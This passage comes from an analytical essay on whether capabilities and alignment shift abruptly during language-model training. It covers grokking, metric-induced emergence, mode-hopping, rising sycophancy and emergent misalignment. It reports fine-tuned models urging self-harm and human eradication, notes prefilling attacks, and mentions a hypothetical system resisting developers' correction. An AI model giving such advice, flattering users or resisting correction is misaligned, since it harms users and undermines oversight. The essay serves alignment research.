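Circuit efficiency cannot be the whole explanation, because it relies on weight decay, and the million-step run on division used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a weaker built-in tendency with the same effect as weight decay. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking mainly to a mismatch between the weight settings that give low error on the training data and those that give low error on unseen data. (The misalignment in the title has nothing to do with AI alignment.) On this account, grokking cannot occur if the two match well, whatever other factors are present. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the effect even in linear regression, so at least some cases do not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. There may well be several causes, since, as *Statistical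 Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out, the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar.

For an experimenter, it matters more that the timing can be controlled. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the arithmetic tasks where it normally appears. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, went further and set the length of the delay. After every training step they rescaled the weights of a small network so that their overall size, the norm, stayed at a chosen value. The network generalized at whatever norm they held it to, but the waiting time T grew exponentially:

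T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5.

Here α is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight-decay strength above, and ρ is the chosen norm divided by the norm at which the network generalizes without intervention. Changing the norm altered the waiting time by a factor of about 19, while changing the learning rate altered it by a factor of about 2. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect. The relationship changed in networks with layer normalization, which largely cancels the effect of overall weight size. Modern language models generally include a similar step, so controlling the waiting time through the norm may not work on them.

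### Grokking in language models

Grokking is harder to study in language models. They see most pretraining texts about once, so there is no long period of repetition after the training set has been fitted. There is also no unseen part of a table to test them on. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) adapted the idea to OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, first circulated in June 2025 as *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, or saved copies, from its pretraining. They counted a training text as memorized from the point where the model's error on it became low and stayed low, and then matched groups of such texts with similar benchmark questions.

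The model started answering correctly long after it had memorized the texts. In four matched groups from mathematics, the delays were 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps, and groups of texts that the model memorized later had longer delays. The model generalized at different times for different groups of data rather than all at once.

The evidence that these transitions are sharp is less convincing than the evidence that they are delayed. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began answering them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy had to rise at its checkpoint, whether or not anything abrupt happened inside the model. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, which makes it hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from pretraining alone.

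Their internal measurements are perhaps more useful. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the training error had levelled off, related texts began to take more similar routes through the experts. The difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, depending on the subject, while training error correlated much less consistently. Unlike the measures for modular addition, this one can be used without understanding the finished mechanism. But the correlations rest on fewer than a dozen checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they show that the measure tracks an improvement already under way, but not whether it could have predicted one.

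In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights from scratch instead of fine-tuning. They tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers split the pairs by whether the critical phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

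In the main experiments, with the 60-million-weight model, five of the six eligible kinds of grammar showed a delay. The model reached 80% accuracy on phrases it had seen in training, then on the others 100 to 900 steps later. Random divisions of the same sentence pairs did not reproduce this lag. For most of these kinds of grammar, the improvement also appeared in a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the 80% threshold. Word frequency could still explain some of the lag, because phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner. Random divisions would not reveal this, because they mix common and rare words. The delays are also far smaller than the thousandfold gap in the original experiment.

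A third experiment tests what a network gains by grokking. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them, in the style of "When was Barack's wife born?" To answer, the network must identify the wife and then recall her year of birth. The training data included each individual fact but left out the combined questions for 5% of them. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps, but its performance on the withheld kind of question stabilized only after a million.

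He and colleagues then checked whether the wife's identity appeared in the intermediate layers before the answer did. On familiar combinations, the networks that had grokked and those that had not followed identical paths. The networks could already chain two facts early in training, and the long training that followed connected the remaining facts to this ability. When the researchers also included joined questions for those facts, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. In another variant, the accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the network was not using the intermediate step.

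Grokking also did not give the network a method it could apply freely to new material. When He and colleagues taught it 2,000 new facts, it could often use one as the first link in a chain, but it failed when the new fact was the second link, unless it received much more data or went through another long delay. Their networks reuse the same weights in successive layers, unlike standard language models, so the result may not apply to those models. Even so, it is evidence that a late jump in accuracy does not always mean a network has gained a new general ability.

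### How far the analogy goes

Grokking is a good model of the jump itself. In modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs goes from poor to nearly perfect over a small part of the run, and an experimenter can change when this happens by changing the data, the weight decay or the weight norm. Two copies of one network could therefore receive the same training data while only one of them jumps, and this comparison is needed to show that a jump caused something. The mechanism is also unusually clear. Some measures of it change smoothly, which suggests that behaviour can jump without a jump inside the network, though how far such jumps depend on the choice of metric is a separate dispute.

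The gain is much narrower than the hypothesis requires. The addition network only gets better at the missing entries of one table. The researchers chose those entries at random, so there is no distribution shift. There is also little sign that separate skills arrive together in larger models. In OLMoE, different groups of data had different delays. The earlier write-up on modular addition speculates that large models go through very many small jumps of this kind at different times, and that these add up to a smooth curve. If so, grokking could be common in large models without producing a sudden gain across many fields at once.

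Grokking also differs from a sharp left turn in its starting point. Before a network groks, it has already fitted its training data, and the jump changes only its answers to other inputs. This has some bearing on safety testing, because training accuracy stays perfect while the network's method changes completely. But a system in a sharp left turn would also be gaining the ability to do new things, whereas the addition network gives the same answers to its training examples before and after it groks.

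The most important gap is that these networks have no alignment property to lose, because their developers wanted only correct answers. In ungrokking, a network loses the capability itself, and the cause is a smaller dataset. Cleanup is closer to what Soares fears, since a new general procedure displaces older parts of the network, but those parts disappear because the training data no longer require them. A behavioural rule that the data still required would probably survive on the training examples, but experiments on arithmetic alone can't show what would happen to it on other examples. To find out, an experimenter would have to train such a rule into the network along with the arithmetic and test it before and after the jump.

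## Whether sudden jumps are real or produced by the metric

In grokking, accuracy jumps while some measures of the network's internal progress change smoothly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains in larger language models also reflect smooth underlying progress. If a jump comes only from how answers are scored, an experiment built around it may lack the sudden capability gain that forms the first part of a sharp left turn.

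### The claim of emergent abilities

The argument began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of examples from the models of the time. Performance typically stayed close to guessing as models grew, then rose well above it past some critical size, which the paper described as a phase transition.

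On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights got almost nothing right. The same was true of Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

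By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of architecture. If dangerous abilities behave like this, a safety test could find no problem in one model even though the next larger model has a serious one.

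### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer needs L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

exact-match accuracy = p^L, and expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p).

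Exact match gives credit only if every token is right. For an answer of 50 tokens, the two measures look very different:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but someone who saw only the last column would think it had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real models are not independent, but the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves a more general version, in which a score with a cut-off jumps even though the underlying confidence rises only in small steps.

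Small tests make the effect worse. At p = 0.90, the model would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, and so appear to have no ability. Testing few model sizes also makes it worse, because it leaves out the middle of the curve. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were publicly available when Schaeffer and colleagues did their work.

They tested the explanation by having those four models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept exact match but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

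They also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model considers the right option most likely and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the sharp improvements disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose. A family of image-reconstruction networks improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off.

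The 92% figure describes which metrics people were using when they reported emergence. It does not show that every one of those abilities would look gradual under another metric, or that the other 8% were genuine. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns only some of those previously reported.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer doesn't have many parts to get right. The metric could still explain some of these jumps, since the multiple-choice grade has a cut-off even when the answer is a single letter.

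### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers use continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 11%.

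Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested saved copies on twelve datasets. On eight of these, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Even the smallest model crossed this threshold once it had trained on enough text. This could explain why abilities seemed to require large models, since larger models reach a lower loss on the same amount of text and so may be the only ones to cross the threshold.

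Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exams when they measured the probability of the correct option, which has no cut-off. They also disputed the earlier use of the Brier score. On a four-option question, a model that always assigns 100% probability to option A gets an average score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always assigns 25% to each option gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, but a change from the first to the second would look like smooth progress. When Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as real improvement, the threshold returns. They suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results, though this depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their scores.

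Du and colleagues found a point on the curve where performance begins to improve and then climbs gradually. The improvement would surprise someone who had extrapolated from the flat part of the curve, but testing the model often enough would show the intermediate stages. The loss value of 2.2 is not a universal constant, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

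The corner can also move. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, described it with the equation

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the level of guessing, A is the slope after the corner and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They fine-tuned saved copies of open models on particular tasks and found that E moved towards weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it further. By extrapolating this shift back to almost no data, they could predict where the ability would emerge without fine-tuning. On MMLU and the mathematical word problems, they could do so using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point. On two other tests, they could predict only about a factor of two ahead.

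Such an ability is sudden but not entirely unpredictable. The result also makes it harder to say when a model lacks a capability, because a model that only guesses when given a few examples may do well after a little fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. In the second case, the jump would show when the ability becomes easy to elicit, which may be well after the model acquires it.

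Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because an LLM is a complex nonlinear system whose behaviour nobody can derive from its individual neurons. That may be true, but it applies as much to abilities that develop gradually as to sudden ones, so it does not help decide whether a particular jump is real.

### Training runs that fall into two groups

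Most graphs of ability against model size use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models of each size many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size.

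At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The number of successful runs rose fairly steadily as the networks grew. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, and some series made up of one run at each size jumped in the same way. Other series, with the same training data and settings, improved almost in a straight line.

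This can create the appearance of a threshold. Suppose 40% of training runs succeed at one network size and 60% succeed at the next size up. An experimenter who trains one network of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The graph would then show a jump from failure to success, although the probability of success rose by only 20 percentage points.

An average over many seeds avoids this mistake but can hide real jumps. If ten networks each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy at a different point in training, their average rises in steps of 10 points, and between 0% and 100% it matches none of the ten. An average can also fall because fewer runs succeed, even if the successful runs do better. Zhao and colleagues found this in a counting task, where average accuracy fell as networks got wider within a certain range of sizes.

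The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition networks by their largest error on any single token of an answer, a measure that changes continuously, so exact match alone did not create them. At least one size threshold was also real. Networks with fewer than three layers never handled the longer numbers well, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger still, so the minimum size for an ability can be well below the size at which people usually notice it.

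The evidence from larger models is more limited. Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with half a billion weights, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it again with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, the runs again split into two groups, including under a continuous measure of error. But the lower group scored near 0%, worse than guessing, because those runs had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The split therefore largely reflected whether a run had learned the format, and it's unclear whether more substantial abilities would behave the same way. A model three times as large learned the format with every seed.

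In another experiment, networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" When the largest networks were trained with different random seeds, most learned the correct rule and applied it consistently, while some applied the wrong one just as consistently. Averaging their scores would make it look as if a typical network had partly learned the correct rule, but few if any had.

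### Sharpness over training, size and time

A change can be sudden with respect to training steps, model size or calendar time, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

Tracking capability over training steps matches the hypothesis most closely, because it follows a single network as it changes. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined open language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps later in a run of 143,000. Exact-match scoring cannot explain this jump, because the measure was a continuous probability for a single token. The timing of the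 jump varied with the seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to continue the repeated sequence.

Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to a likely cause, a change in the attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that something inside the network had changed. However, each of their main tests used only one example, so these are jumps in very narrow abilities.

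A smooth overall loss does not rule out sudden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found support for the speculation, from the work on modular addition, that many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. They trained a network on addition and grouped examples whose errors fell at similar times, which separated the digit positions. When they also separated the effects of different directions of change in the weights, they could identify the skill of carrying a digit, which the error curves alone had not revealed. Averaging over examples can therefore hide a jump, much as averaging over seeds can.

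A jump in ability across model sizes is a difference between separate networks. No single network gains the ability, because the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained separately from the smaller ones. For the same reason, no network can lose an alignment property between one size and the next. If the larger model is less honest, the same training produced a different result in it, which is a serious problem but does not involve an honest system becoming dishonest.

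How suddenly an ability appears in calendar time depends on developers' decisions as well as on how networks learn. In the table of 50-token answers, p might rise from 0.90 to 0.99 over five releases or in one, depending on how much computation the developer adds each time. If pretraining loss falls faster, as OpenAI's did in 2026, models will reach any given loss threshold sooner. A jump during training may also end long before the public sees the model. Fine-tuning can also give an existing model an ability it appeared to lack a week earlier, without any new pretraining.

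### Consequences for experiments

Performance on a task can jump suddenly even when the token-level curve is smooth, because many real tasks are scored by something like exact match. If breaking into a computer network takes 50 steps and one mistake ends the attempt, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost always fail, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually succeed. Snell and colleagues make the related point that the metric that matters for policy may be discontinuous. The threshold is less sharp if the system can keep trying after it fails, since even the weaker system would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

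A jump that appears only in exact-match scores is not a phase transition, and this affects which version of the hypothesis an experiment can test. In one version, a general method displaces a network's narrow rules and its alignment training together. That requires an abrupt change inside the network, which gradual improvement gives no reason to expect. In another, alignment fails because the system gains new options, such as a realistic way to avoid shutdown. Smooth improvement could be sufficient for this, since the system only has to become reliable enough to use those options. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms, so an experimenter would need to look for internal changes directly.

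The results on random seeds suggest comparing the runs that gained an ability with those that did not, since both groups had identical training, including the same data and number of steps. If the runs that gained the ability also lose an alignment property more often, the new ability is a plausible cause, though the seed might have affected both. Averaging capability and alignment separately over all the runs would hide this relationship.

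Alignment scores can mislead in the same way as capability scores. Suppose a test counts a model as safe only if it declines all of 50 harmful requests. If the model's chance of declining each one falls from 99% to 90%, its chance of passing falls from about 60% to 0.5%. To an experimenter who used this test alongside a smooth measure of capability, alignment would seem to collapse while capability rose steadily, even though the model's chance of declining each request had fallen gradually.

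## Abrupt changes during language-model training, including changes in alignment

The experiments on attention heads showed that a sudden change in behaviour can reflect a sudden change inside a network, but they measured only capabilities. A sharp left turn also involves a change in alignment, so it matters whether alignment ever shifts abruptly during training, and whether it shifts at the same time as capabilities.

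### Induction heads

The standard example of an abrupt change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A before, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head can then attend to a position just after an earlier A and copy the token there. This works for any A and B, so it is a general rule and not a list of memorized phrases.

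Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by subtracting its loss on the 500th token from its loss on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

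Two interventions suggest that induction heads caused the sudden improvement in in-context learning. One-layer transformers normally cannot form these heads, and they never showed this improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form them, one-layer models improved too, and larger models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so experimenters can partly control when it forms.

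The new circuit also made some predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursley", which occurs repeatedly, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before. This is a small case of a new ability disrupting an existing one, though predicting surnames is not an alignment property.

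*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of a model's interpretable internal features begin to form around one point in pretraining, with more complex ones following later. Some of these early structures matter for alignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users without good reason). In the open model OLMo-3-7B, these directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished model.

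Olsson and colleagues warned that undesired behaviour could emerge as abruptly as in-context learning did, but they did not test for this. In-context learning also emerged so early in pretraining that the models had no alignment to lose.

### Mode-hopping in pretraining

Induction heads form once and stay, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found a much less orderly pattern later in pretraining. They tested OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with many published checkpoints. In each of their six tests, the model can either follow a shallow pattern or do the task, and the two lead to different answers.

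| Test | Example | Shallow answer | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible claims | Obviously true or false claims, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
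| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | About 90 harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, then a question about his doctor | None fixed | Theo Morell |

On the arithmetic version of the successive-answers test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. In the hidden-identity test, the same model named Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints. Its training loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable throughout.

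Several simple explanations do not account for the hops. The hops remained when Wen and colleagues used continuous probabilities, so the metric does not cause them. The model performed steadily on ten common datasets, which makes general noise unlikely. One more training step changed almost nothing, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

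Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is competition for capacity. A network has limited room, so general circuits compete with shallow ones that it learned earlier, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which of them win. Larger models generalized more often and hopped mainly on harder tasks, which fits this account. In a small follow-up, the researchers continued training one checkpoint on data that had favoured either pattern-matching or generalization in the original run. Both kinds of data steadied the model in the intended direction, though the researchers tried this on only one test. The explanation is still a conjecture. The developers had shuffled the data, so successive stretches should have been very similar, and the circuits would have to be finely balanced for such small differences to move a score from 81% to 0%.

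The hops were also mostly separate. Even for two datasets of film reviews, the correlation between checkpoints' scores on one and their scores on the other was only 0.43. This counts against the optional claim that capabilities in different domains generalize together, although the correlations were higher in larger models.

Mode-hopping also affected later training. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The researchers also gave both checkpoints general post-training on 50,000 examples, including 1,000 safety examples, and then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of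 a harmful answer for the model to continue. Robustness was 53% for the earlier checkpoint and 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also generalized better in both respects than the final checkpoints from pretraining and from midtraining, the stage after pretraining.

The checkpoint that generalized better in reasoning also generalized better in alignment, whereas Soares expects alignment to fall behind. But this mainly compares two checkpoints that the researchers chose because they were extreme. They also added the safety training after the hops, so the result shows how well a model responds to alignment training, not how a hop affects alignment it already has.

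### What reversals do to the idea of a single turn

Soares describes a single transition from a safe period to a dangerous one. Mode-hopping suggests that a general way of solving problems can arrive, disappear and come back while the training process stays the same. In a May 2026 post, the first version of their work, Wen and colleagues said they had become more sceptical of "any simple phase-transition model" of pretraining.

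This makes before-and-after comparisons risky. OLMo3-32B's arithmetic collapsed between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens but was back to its earlier level by 2.21 trillion, so an experimenter who tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would have found no change. If an alignment score fell just after a capability rose, the fall could likewise be a hop that would soon have reversed. Showing a lasting turn would take many checkpoints before and after the jump.

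However, reversals don't rule out a sharp left turn. OLMo3 returned to the general mode because its developers kept training it, and nothing the model did could affect that. OpenMind's system would try to stop its developers from correcting it, so a change that might otherwise have been temporary could become permanent. Even without resistance, developers eventually stop training and release a checkpoint, whose mode then stays fixed.

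### Sudden changes in sycophancy

Sycophancy can change abruptly when developers change the training data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured it at 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. The researchers presented a moral verdict as the model's own earlier answer, for example that it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The user then disagreed, and the researchers measured how much more likely the model was to change the verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions during midtraining.

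Other models changed at other points in training. For Apertus 8B, the difference rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning, and K2-Horizon was already yielding at its first available checkpoint. On a separate test, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that sycophancy in SmolLM3 rose from 24.5% after midtraining to 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was still less sycophantic than the base model, so this trait also moved in both directions, falling before it rose.

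It is unclear whether capability changed at the same time. Before its jump, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral remark. Afterwards it did so at most 41% of the time, because the rate when it was pushed was 59 percentage points higher and could not exceed 100%. Part of the jump therefore comes from the model becoming steadier when nobody pushed it, which may mean that it was getting better at following a conversation. But Huang and Cai note that they cannot isolate a cause, because data, training objectives and other factors changed together.

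### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that they could deliberately produce broad changes in alignment by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication.

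*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. What the model learned therefore seems to depend on the intent that the examples imply, and not on the flaws in the code alone. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a partial explanation from a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than one that misbehaves only in the training domain. If a direction for "evil" has existed since early pretraining, strengthening it may be simpler than learning a special rule about code.

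The result also depends on when the fine-tuning starts. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. An experimenter who used only one checkpoint could have found either effect.

### How sharp the transition is

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) studied the timing with a very small weight update called a rank-1 adapter. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two vectors, a and b:

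W′ = W + α b aᵀ,

where α is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. To detect a change of course, they compared a vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

s(t) = cos(v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎).

The value of s is −1 if v moves in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if v turns back on itself completely. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found that the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. It also reports that Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly training pushes on the weights. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning.

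Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not confirm this link. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The model became misaligned, and s(t) spiked around step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases of training.

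Rao and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment with safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to be enough, and the model then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. This apparent resistance was largely an artifact of answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Emergent misalignment, like mode-hopping, turned out to be reversible.

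Other follow-ups differ on how sudden the change is. In most cases Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment rose logarithmically, and so fairly smoothly, as the loss on the training data fell. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a later and sharper change. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared the two. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds.

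In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the two copies stayed about equally aligned until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Alignment then dropped sharply. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference between the copies was not statistically significant, so a smaller decline could have begun earlier. When they used reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared after only about 39% of the training progress, and stopping early enough to prevent it meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

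Part of the problem is how misalignment is measured. Most studies use another model to grade answers from 0 to 100 and count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. This cut-off could make a gradual decline look sudden. The measured rate also depends on the questions. In the original study, eight questions the researchers had selected as interesting gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

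### A change in alignment without a capability jump

In the DeepSeek run, the model first mastered a task and then its alignment failed, which looks somewhat like a miniature sharp left turn. But the task was to write insecure code, so the skill it acquired was the fault the researchers were training into it. The copy trained on secure code also practiced programming and did not become misaligned to the same degree, so the difference comes from what the examples taught, not from an increase in programming ability.

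*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated alignment from capability even more clearly. Two models fine-tuned on answers written in an evil character became broadly misaligned, while their scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, hardly changed. A model can also become misaligned when it learns to exploit faulty rewards, but these fine-tuning experiments involve no comparable gain in skill. They show that a model can lose trained good behaviour quickly and across many subjects after a very small change to its weights. Testing whether a capability jump could have the same effect would require training data that adds a large new ability without also demonstrating bad behaviour.

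## Ambiguous goals exposed by a change of environment or curriculum

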